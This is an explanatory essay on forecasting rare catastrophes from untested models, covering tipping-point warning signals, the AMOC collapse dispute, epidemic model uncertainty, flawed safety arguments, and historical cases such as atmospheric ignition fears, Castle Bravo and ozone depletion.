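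In structured population models, which track groups such as young and adult animals separately, a population can collapse without the usual warning. Ecologists call these collapses "silent catastrophes". A survey that counts only adults could look steady while the whole population is close to collapse. Measuring a better variable would help, but choosing one requires knowing which part of the system is slowing, and people often want a general-purpose indicator because they don't know this.

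Warnings can also be short when one system drives another. Ashwin and colleagues modelled a slow "upstream" system that affects a faster "downstream" one. Extrapolating the downstream system's stability works only while its surroundings change at a steady pace, and they suddenly change much faster if the upstream system tips. The downstream warning then typically lasts about as long as the upstream tipping. For example, if the original pressure builds over centuries but the upstream system collapses in ten years, the downstream system gives at most about a decade of warning.

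### False alarms

Rising variance can be a false alarm. In the formula, variance doubles when the recovery rate halves, but it also doubles when σ² does, with no change in stability. Autocorrelation does not depend on the strength of the random pushes, but it rises if each push lasts longer.

Slowing also occurs before changes that are smooth and reversible. Rietkerk and colleagues ran two versions of a simple model of Atlantic circulation, one with a positive feedback strong enough to create a tipping point and one with a feedback too weak to do so. As they added fresh water, the variance, the autocorrelation and a third indicator designed to allow for persistent noise all rose significantly in both versions.

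Chekroun and Lucarini give a more extreme example, a system of two variables whose recovery rates never change. Altering how the variables interact makes disturbances grow temporarily before they die away. The variance rose by three orders of magnitude and the autocorrelation reached 0.9997. These signals look more alarming than those of a real approach to a fold, but the system was never close to tipping.

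Changes in measurement can have similar effects. Researchers often fill the many gaps in old climate records with averages or smooth estimates, which vary less than real observations, so the variance can rise as the gaps become rarer. A single large event can also cause a misleading rise in variance. In a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the Samalas eruption of 1257, the variance rose significantly at places covering 24% of the Earth's surface. The overall pattern was no longer significant once Rietkerk and colleagues allowed for the fact that neighbouring places tend to vary together.

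A forecaster therefore needs the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the same signal appears without an approaching tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues compare the problem to a car alarm. A burglary will probably set it off, but most alarms have other causes, such as a passing truck. In their worked example, they used the simple Atlantic model to calculate how probable a statistically significant upward trend was with and without a tipping point. The likelihood ratio was 0.19, so the trend was about five times as probable without one. Someone who initially put the probability of approaching tipping at one in three should lower it to 8.7% after seeing the trend. The trend and the model settings were arbitrary, so the result can't be applied to the real Atlantic, but it shows that a statistically significant "warning" can be evidence against tipping.

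Another mistake comes from testing indicators only on systems known to have tipped. Boettiger and Hastings described it in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Ritchie and Sieber report that Boettiger and Hastings found more false positives in simulated systems that had changed state purely by chance. Before a chance jump, the system has usually moved towards the boundary between states, and this final movement can look like slowing down.

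Suppose 1,000 lakes are all equally stable and 50 of them change state by chance (again with invented numbers). The indicator rises beforehand in 30 of those 50, and also in 95 of the other 950. A researcher who studies only the 50 sees the indicator rise in 60% of them and may wrongly conclude that they were losing stability. Of all 125 lakes where the indicator rose, only 24% changed state. By studying only lakes that had changed state, the researcher made much the same mistake as the man who sought out centenarians to learn about their diet.

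### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools and sinks, then returns south at depth. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, and the fresher water there sinks less easily, which weakens the circulation further. Added rain and meltwater could therefore push the circulation towards a tipping point.

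In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

Direct measurements of the circulation do not go back far enough for such an estimate, so they used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic as an indicator of its strength. They fitted the fold equation, with random noise and a few extra parameters, to this record, assuming that conditions had been constant until some date and had worsened at a constant rate since then. They chose the parameter values that make the observed temperature changes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Extending this trend gives the year in which the stable state disappears.

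They obtained an interval by parametric bootstrapping, as the 2023 preprint of a critique by Ben-Yami and colleagues explains. They simulated many records from the fitted model and estimated a tipping date from each. The spread of these dates shows how far chance could have moved the estimate if the model is right. It does not account for structural error, such as a missing process or the wrong kind of noise.

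In the published critique, *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) tested the Ditlevsens' method on systems whose behaviour they knew. They first simulated 10,000 records from a system with no tipping point, but with a drifting average and increasingly persistent noise. The method gave a tipping date every time because it assumes that the system will tip, so getting a date is no evidence of a tipping point.

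On records from the exact equation it was built for, the method did better than two alternatives that extrapolate the usual indicators. But it predicted tipping too early when the noise became more persistent, or when the records came from a slightly more detailed model of the AMOC, even though that model also has a fold. The standard check of how well the equation fits the data missed the problem, because the wrong equation fitted these records about as well as it had fitted the real record. This is partly a question of identifiability, or whether the data can determine a model's parameters.

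Some of the assumptions also look doubtful for the real ocean. The fitted equation implies that disturbances to the AMOC fade in about a third of a year, whereas in detailed climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over 5 to 100 years. A slow natural swing could then look like a trend towards tipping. The assumption that conditions worsen steadily is a problem for the future as well as the past. The logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, which determines its warming effect, has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850, but according to Ben-Yami and colleagues, it would keep doing so only under an extreme scenario with a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy.

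They then applied the Ditlevsens' method to other records of the real ocean:

| Data used | Estimated tipping time |
|---|---|
| The Ditlevsens' temperature indicator, from three data sets | From the 2000s to the 3000s |
| Three temperature indicators, from the same data sets | From the 2000s to beyond 4700, and in some cases never |
| 200 versions of one data set, reflecting its uncertainties | Ranges spanning thousands of years, with up to almost a quarter of the versions never tipping |

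The data sets differ mainly in how their makers filled the gaps. Variance increased over the whole period only in the data set the Ditlevsens used, and at least part of that increase was an artefact of processing.

This seems to be a strong case against the predicted date and its narrow interval, but a much weaker case that the AMOC is safe, since a method that cannot date a collapse cannot rule one out either. Ben-Yami and colleagues similarly say that detecting a loss of stability takes fewer assumptions than predicting when a system will tip. In earlier work, they found that signs of slowing in the AMOC remained significant after they allowed for uncertainty in the data. Those signs could still come from the subpolar gyre, a nearby current system that may have its own tipping point.

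Rietkerk and colleagues note that the AMOC often tips in simple models but rarely in the most detailed ones. The detailed models may include stabilising processes that the simple ones leave out, or they may be too stable. The slowing should probably raise one's estimate of the risk somewhat. By how much depends on how often such slowing would appear without a tipping point, which Rietkerk and colleagues think researchers have not studied enough.

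### Newer indicators

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on variance and autocorrelation as warning signs. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's behaviour as a combination of simple patterns, each of which decays or oscillates at its own rate. Far from tipping, a few patterns reproduce the behaviour well. The indicator is the error in this reproduction, which should grow as tipping approaches. For rate-induced tipping, the calculation includes the outside driver, so that the error also grows when the system fails to keep up with changes in the driver.

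In their simulations of simple systems, this indicator was generally better than the older ones at distinguishing runs that tipped from runs that did not. They also tested it on five real data sets, including a laboratory population of cyanobacteria and a 1996 blackout in the western United States. They report that it gave earlier or clearer signals than variance in several of these. But all five data sets recorded known transitions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the indicator would raise a false alarm in systems that did not tip.

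For the AMOC, Nathaniel and colleagues used only simulations. In ten runs of a detailed NASA climate model, the circulation stayed fairly strong in eight and became much weaker in two. The indicator rose earlier and more strongly in those two, increasing markedly around model year 2150. Two cases are very few. A more basic difficulty, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the increase in their simple AMOC model of rate-induced tipping was hard to interpret without comparing it to runs that did not tip. Such a comparison is impossible for the real Atlantic because there is only one.

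Chekroun and Lucarini offer a way to detect some false alarms. They use Ruelle-Pollicott resonances, the rates at which a noisy system's fluctuations decay and oscillate, and compare the slowest decay rate with the rate inferred from the variance and the noise. For a broad class of systems, the slowest decay rate cannot exceed the inferred rate. A higher rate indicates that interactions between variables are amplifying the fluctuations, so a large variance need not mean that the system has lost stability.

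They proved this result mathematically and tested the ratio on simulated records from their two-variable example, for which they already knew the right answer. They have not yet applied the ratio to observations, and they propose testing it next on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. Their theory does not yet cover rate-induced tipping.

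## What can a model of the dynamics tell us before the outcome is known?

With a model of the dynamics, we can work out what would happen if a system changes by certain rules, including outcomes that nobody has observed yet. The warning signals near a tipping point come mostly from a system's own record. A model requires more knowledge of how the system works, but it can produce a forecast when there is hardly any record, and it can sometimes help estimate a hidden variable.

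In January 2020, Joseph Wu, a disease modeller at the University of Hong Kong, was following reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan. A few cases had appeared in Thailand and Japan. Only a small share of Wuhan's residents fly abroad in any week, so even a few cases abroad suggested a large outbreak in the city. If one infected resident in 1,000 had flown abroad (an invented figure), three cases abroad would imply about 3,000 in Wuhan. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), Wu's group concluded by the end of the month that Wuhan had tens of thousands of cases, when officials had reported a couple of thousand.

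### Building a forecast

To forecast how such an outbreak will develop, a modeller starts by choosing the state variables, which describe the system at any moment. The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). The modeller then writes rules for how people move between these groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

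dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate is γ, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

At first almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − γ. Suppose this rate is 0.25 a day, which means that infections double about every 2.8 days. Early case counts give the difference between β and γ, but the size of the epidemic depends on their ratio, R₀ = β/γ, which is the number of people each early case infects. If nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease is the solution of:

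z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

Epidemics with the same early growth can therefore end very differently:

| Average infectious period | Early growth rate per day | R₀ | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25 | 1.25 | 37% |
| 4 days | 0.25 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 days | 0.25 | 3.5 | 97% |

Modellers therefore measure parameters separately where they can. Doctors can learn how long people stay infectious by following individual patients, well before the epidemic peaks. If they find that the average is between 3 and 5 days, the forecast narrows to between 71% and 85%.

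Most models have several uncertain parameters. The modeller draws a value for each from its plausible range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on those parameters. Chance can add to the spread, especially in small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* uses theoretical models to show that an outbreak's final size can remain highly uncertain even if the forecaster knows the parameters perfectly.

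When nobody has measured a parameter, modellers may have to take its value from a similar case. Early COVID-19 models used figures from SARS, a disease caused by a related virus. Quanta Magazine reports that the first data from China soon showed that the new disease was spreading about twice as fast as SARS, and that much of the spread happened before people had symptoms.

Before they know the outcome, modellers can check a model against past data, preferably data they did not use to choose its parameters. They can also test parts of the system separately, as engineers do when they vibrate an aircraft on the ground. A good fit to past data is often weaker evidence than it seems, because models that fit the same data can produce very different forecasts.

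### Two curves with the same beginning

Logistic growth shows how this can happen. It starts out exponential and slows as it approaches a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is now the number of cases so far, and r is the early growth rate. The term in brackets is the fraction of that rate remaining. Suppose two epidemics both have an r of 0.25 a day, but one will stop at 10,000 cases and the other at 1,000,000.

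| Cases so far | Slowing if the ceiling is 10,000 | Slowing if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.5% |

At 100 cases, the smaller epidemic produces 24.75 new cases a day and the larger one 25.00. Even with perfect reporting, chance typically moves a daily count of 25 up or down by about 5, which is twenty times the difference. Averaging about 400 days of counts at this level would reduce the noise to the size of the difference, but the smaller epidemic reaches half its ceiling in less than three weeks. The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same data, and a growth rate 1% lower with a distant ceiling would produce almost the same counts as the smaller epidemic.

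This is an identifiability problem. The data constrain the growth rate r fairly well but barely constrain the ceiling K, so a forecaster can choose either ceiling and still fit the record.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, studied how parameter uncertainty changes as an epidemic develops. They simulated outbreaks with known parameters, added noise, and fitted the models to progressively longer parts of each record. In a version of the logistic model, the final size was the hardest parameter to estimate, and its uncertainty fell sharply only once the data extended past the peak. In a model with a separate group for people who have caught the disease but cannot yet pass it on, counts of infectious and recovered people helped considerably in estimating the parameters. With short, noisy records, even a narrow confidence interval could miss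 the true value.

A very small error in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, showed this with a formula by Pearl and Reed, which fits a logistic curve through three equally spaced observations. In one of their examples, the last observation comes a third of the way to the peak of new infections. If that count is 0.35% too low, the formula gives a ceiling about half the true one. If it is 0.35% too high, no logistic curve fits, because growth does not slow across the three points.

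They also fitted logistic curves to the first third of the first COVID-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched the data up to that point but gave accurate forecasts for only about four more days. Changes in behaviour and testing partly explain why the forecasts failed. But Prasse and colleagues argue that long-term forecasts would have been difficult even if the logistic curve had been almost exactly right.

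### The Spanish epidemic in March 2020

Similar difficulties affect forecasts of whether an epidemic will come under control. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) examined this in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, using Spain's first COVID-19 wave. They added a group of confined people to the basic epidemic model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because their jobs require it or they break the rules.

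While infections are still a small share of the population, the model has a threshold. Confinement eventually stops the epidemic if:

R₀ × p/(p + q) < 1

If measures lower the reproduction number but leave it above 1, the growth in infections slows, then continues exponentially at a lower rate until the disease begins to run out of susceptible people. The curve of infections also bends if the number falls below 1, so the bend does not show that the measures will succeed.

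Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official Spanish figures up to 29 March 2020, taking the closure of schools on 11 March as the start of confinement. They used a Bayesian method, which gives a range of parameter values weighted by probability instead of a single best fit. The model matched the past data well, but across the range of parameter values, confinement brought the epidemic under control in only 26% of cases and merely slowed the spread in the rest.

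With the typical values that Castro and colleagues fitted, 6.2% of susceptible people enter confinement each day, 0.7% of confined people leave it, and infections keep growing. If only 0.2% left each day, infections would peak about two months after confinement began. By 29 March, 18 days into confinement, active cases would have differed by only about 7% between the two scenarios, which is why the data could not show whether infections would peak or keep growing. Castro and colleagues warn that fitted values like these need not match the real rates, because the model leaves out so much.

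Better reporting would not have removed the uncertainty. One test used artificial data generated from the model itself, with no missing or mistaken counts and with parameters for which confinement fails. Fitting the model to the growth phase of these data still produced a wide range of possible paths and a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

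Active cases in Spain peaked around 18 April. This does not show that 26% was too low, because the forecast was for the earlier, weaker measures, and on 30 March the government closed all businesses that did not provide key services. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that closure. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, Castro and colleagues could only narrow the end of the epidemic, which they defined as fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases, to a period of about three months.

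### Structural error

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from the parameters. A model can also have structural error, a fault in its form such as a missing process, which can make a forecast wrong for every plausible parameter value.

In 2020, a team led by the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov built a model to help the University of Illinois reopen its campus. The model allowed for wide uncertainty about how students would mix, how well testing and isolation would work, and how many infected students would have no symptoms. It also included how the virus spreads through the air when people talk through a mask or shout in a bar. The results suggested that testing every student twice a week, along with masks and other measures, would prevent exponential spread. One week into the semester, nearly 800 students had tested positive, more than the model had projected for the entire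 period up to Thanksgiving.

Some students had gone to parties after testing positive and being told to quarantine. "What we didn't anticipate was that they would break the law," Goldenfeld told Quanta Magazine. Running the model more times could not have revealed this, because each run would have varied only the quantities the team had thought to include.

The logistic example shows how misleading the spread of runs can be. Suppose a forecaster at 100 cases wrongly assumes that growth will stay exponential, and estimates a rate of between 0.24 and 0.26 a day. Runs across this range predict about 180 million to 600 million cases after 60 days. If the true ceiling is 10,000, every run is too high by a factor of about 18,000 or more. More runs would fill in the same range without correcting the error.

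More data can make a forecaster more confident in a wrong model. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) shows that when a fitting method ignores structural error, extra data can narrow the uncertainty bands even though they don't cover the gap between the model and the observations. Fitting can also give the parameters false values that compensate for the structural error and hide it.

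Several methods can expose some of these faults. If no parameter values can reproduce the observations, even after allowing for measurement error, the fault probably lies in the model's structure. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) uses this test and leaves the affected observations out of the fit so they do not distort the parameters. *CLUBB-SILHS* (2017) describes another method, for atmospheric models, in which the model is fitted to two data sets separately. If a parameter needs a different value for each, part of the model's structure must be wrong.

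Both methods can detect a fault only if it affects the observations, so a model can pass both and still fail under new conditions. In work on models of ion channels, which let charged particles through cell membranes, *Empirical quantification of predictive uncertainty due to model discrepancy* (2023) explains that a faulty model may fit each of several experiments reasonably well, but with different parameter values each time. These values can give vastly different predictions for an experiment nobody has run.

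Statisticians sometimes correct for structural error with an approach by Kennedy and O'Hagan, which treats an observation as the sum of the model's result, a systematic discrepancy and measurement noise. They estimate the discrepancy from the gap between the model and the data. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) points out that this cannot calibrate the error in a quantity for which there are no data. For a risk without early evidence, that is usually the quantity that matters most, so the forecaster needs some other reason to think the model's error in it is small.

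### When the argument may be wrong

A forecaster can at least allow for faults that nobody has found. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a way to do this for risks that experts consider extremely improbable. Its main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a black hole.

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X if A is true, but the people at risk need to know the overall probability:

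P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's overall estimate. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

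A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into those in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculations. One analysis behind the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 3 in 1,000.

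Very small stated risks can therefore be misleading. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. In the example above, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would leave the overall risk at about one in a million.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance that a flawed argument undermines a risk assessment. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings for using more than one line of reasoning. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black holes the collider produced would quickly decay. Black holes that did not decay would be dangerous only if they could rapidly lose their electric charge, which also seems physically implausible. And if both arguments failed, black holes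 capable of consuming the Earth quickly should already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe. If three arguments were fully independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But arguments that share authors and physical theories are unlikely to be that independent.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which is itself a guess. In the same example, a value of 10% gives an overall risk of about 1 in 10,000, while a value of one in a million gives 2 in a billion, barely above what the report claimed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to use for the collider, so they ask instead how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and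 the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

A flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real, however. Ord and colleagues' own example shows this. After the American collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument had made no correction for the anthropic shadow. With that correction, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, well *below* the earlier bound. (Whether this was really a flaw depends on whether the correction is needed at all.)

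The formula shows how much the result depends on the fallback, but it does not supply the fallback. That should probably be whatever a forecaster would believe without the argument, based on past cases, other arguments and whether anyone can describe a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. Some critics worried that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world.

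It also lowers alarming forecasts. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of catastrophe, but there is a 50% chance that the model is flawed, and without it the forecaster would put the risk at 1%. The overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.455

The forecast falls from 90% to about 45%. This is a much larger change in percentage points than in the collider example, but it only halves the risk, and 45% is still very high. To get below 10% with the same fallback, the forecaster would have to think the model had about a 90% chance of being flawed.

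Doubt about a model therefore moves a forecast towards the fallback, which may be higher or lower than the model's estimate. Someone who raises the possibility of structural error only against alarming models, or only against reassuring ones, applies the formula in only one direction.

### Costs and merits of relying on models

Models can produce precise numbers from very uncertain assumptions, and people often take the numbers too literally. Goldenfeld said his team's model was meant to show whether a set of measures could work, not to predict the number of cases on a given day in November. That is a reasonable defence of building the model, but the university still needed to know whether the measures *would* work.

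Choosing a model's structure also leaves room for bias. Ord and colleagues point out that someone who expects or wants a particular result is more likely to reach it, whether they are defending a project or protesting against it. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists groupthink and a lack of transparency among the reasons forecasts failed, along with poor data and wrong assumptions. Adding detail to a model may supply a missing process, but Castro and colleagues note that models with many parameters can often fit the same data in many different ways.

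It can also be hard to learn from a model's record. An epidemic, unlike a hurricane, changes course when people respond to a forecast. If a model predicts a disaster and the government acts in time, the disaster may not happen, and nobody can easily tell whether the model was right.

With a model, researchers can estimate the effects of actions nobody has taken. Spain could not have learned from counts of past cases what would happen if fewer people left confinement. Researchers can also use a model to find out which measurements would be most useful. Karami and colleagues, for example, found that counts of infectious and recovered people made some parameters much easier to estimate. Because modellers have to write down their assumptions, critics can examine each one and see what happens when they change it.

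Some conclusions hold even when the forecast is very uncertain. Castro and colleagues could not say when Spain's epidemic would peak, or whether it would peak at all under the existing measures. But the 74% chance that those measures would fail was a good reason to strengthen them. They also argued that a slowdown in infections did not justify waiting.

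## How have forecasts from untested models turned out?

Untested models have produced some accurate forecasts and some badly wrong ones, including both overestimates and underestimates. The five cases here all concern the atmosphere. In each, researchers had to forecast something nobody had yet observed, although they could usually test parts of the model first.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of an atomic bomb setting the air on fire. Light atomic nuclei fuse at extreme temperatures, which releases heat. If nitrogen near the explosion fused and heated the surrounding air enough for its nitrogen to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*,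 point out that when the first bomb exploded, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had any data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The best-known calculation is in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. This was a year after the Trinity test, so the report is a forecast only for the larger bombs that followed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, writes on Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is unclear whether physicists had relied on exactly the same argument before the test.

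Konopinski and his co-authors compared two rates. Very hot air gains energy when its nitrogen nuclei fuse. It loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around it. The ratio of the two is what they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Because there were no measurements, the calculation used assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. It treated nitrogen nuclei as fusing about as often as their physical size would allow, and took each fusion to release 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts), the most any likely reaction could supply.

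Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin shrank as the temperature rose. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the report's lowest safety factor, about 1.6, at a temperature just beyond 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if a bomb could produce such a temperature. To sustain a reaction, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air at least 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because fusion products would escape from a smaller sphere before giving up their energy. On the report's figures, more than a million kilograms of bomb material would have to fission completely, even if all the energy went into heating the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees.

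The report ended less confidently. It said there was a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. It also said that a reaction which stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In terms of the formula for flawed arguments, the report gave the risk if its argument was sound and acknowledged that the argument might not be.

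In the early 1950s, Alexander Zucker and others at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the weakest part of the calculation by measuring how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less probable than Konopinski and his co-authors had assumed, so the error was in the direction they had intended. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what ignition would require. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's account of their paper, igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

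No explosion has ignited the atmosphere, not even the 50-megaton Soviet test in 1961. This is weaker evidence than the Oak Ridge measurements, because a test below any ignition threshold reveals little about a larger bomb.

The report left out one reaction, in which neutrons from the explosions turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, the tests had doubled the relative concentration of carbon-14 in the air. But this reaction did not affect whether the air would burn. An incomplete model can still answer a narrow question correctly if the missing process has little effect on the answer.

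### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, called Castle Bravo, released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as about 5 to 6.

The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons readily turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the designers expected lithium-7 to be essentially inert, but that fast neutrons from the fusion reactions split it and produced extra tritium.

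This story may not be true, though it would be a good example of structural error. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest*, note that it is often repeated and state that it is false. They add that lithium-7 was already of interest during this period because separating out lithium-6 was expensive. The size of the error in the yield is well established, but its cause is too uncertain to support a lesson about missing reactions.

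*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, says that the yield was "not a total surprise". At the request of the scientific staff, the designers had calculated a maximum yield as well as a most probable one, and they sent both by radiotelegram on 18 February. The designers and the staff thought the maximum could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force based protective measures for people on the maximum yield and measures for equipment on the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered aircraft to keep a distance based on his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this order may have saved lives.

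Despite these precautions, fallout exposed about 665 residents of nearby islands downwind to too much radiation, and the task force had to evacuate Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the larger yield worsened the exposure but was not its main cause. A later 7-megaton test, close to Bravo's predicted yield, also produced a cloud that rose to 94,000 feet and spread 45 miles across within ten minutes. They conclude that Bravo would have contaminated Rongelap and Rongerik even if its yield had matched the prediction.

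The more serious mistake was in the fallout forecast. Planners had not adequately allowed for radioactive material falling from the top of the mushroom cloud, in the stratosphere. They had very little experience of large explosions at ground level. The main surface test they could scale up was a 1.1-kiloton explosion in the Nevada desert, and Bravo was more than 13,000 times as powerful. Under the scaling rule that researchers used afterwards, distances grow with the cube root of the yield, so the Nevada fallout pattern would extend about 24 times as far. Even with Bravo's actual yield, this method put dangerous fallout far from the inhabited atolls. The planners had little confidence in extrapolating from Nevada, because Bikini had wet coral instead of dry soil and its winds were more complicated.

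Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly blamed an unexpected change in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this too. In the upper layers that mattered, the wind differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. (Their history defends the task force on several points, but here it replaces an excuse about the weather with a mistake in the forecast.)

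Even after the explosion, it was hard to identify the faulty part of the fallout model. Three research groups reconstructed the fallout, and all three reconstructions matched the radiation readings from the islands reasonably well, although one group put 90% of the radioactive material in the head of the cloud and another put 80% in its stem. Bravo's fallout had landed mostly on unmonitored ocean, so there was too little data to tell which reconstruction was right. Scientists collected seawater after a similar test two months later, and the contamination fitted the model with most of the material in the head. In 1956, aircraft flew through the clouds of other large surface explosions and measured radiation 5 to 10 times as strong in the head as in the stem.

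### Ozone

In 1971, James Lovelock measured traces of CCl₃F, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), in the air over the Atlantic. CFCs are industrial gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered whether scientists knew enough to predict what would happen to the gas. In his Nobel lecture, Rowland (1995) recalls proposing to study this question in 1973 to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed as long as he took some of the money from his work on radioactivity.

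He and Mario Molina published their answer the following year. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The main cycle has two steps:

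Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Scientists could test much of the theory well before any ozone loss was detectable. In a laboratory, they could measure each reaction and the wavelengths of ultraviolet light that break up CFCs. In 1975, balloon measurements showed that CFC concentrations fell with height in the stratosphere much as the theory predicted. The following year, researchers detected ClO there. But nobody could yet detect the predicted ozone loss, because the loss expected by then was smaller than the natural variation in ozone. Waiting to detect it would also have allowed more damage, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and the loss would have continued long after production stopped.

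Forecasts of the eventual loss changed considerably as laboratories revised the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences published a series of estimates, which assumed that CFC emissions would continue at roughly the rate of the time:

| Assessment | Estimated eventual loss of global ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
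| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

One large increase came after a new measurement showed that HO₂ reacts with nitric oxide much faster than chemists had thought. Later measurements reduced the estimates again. By 1984, someone following these reports could reasonably have concluded that the problem was less serious than it had seemed.

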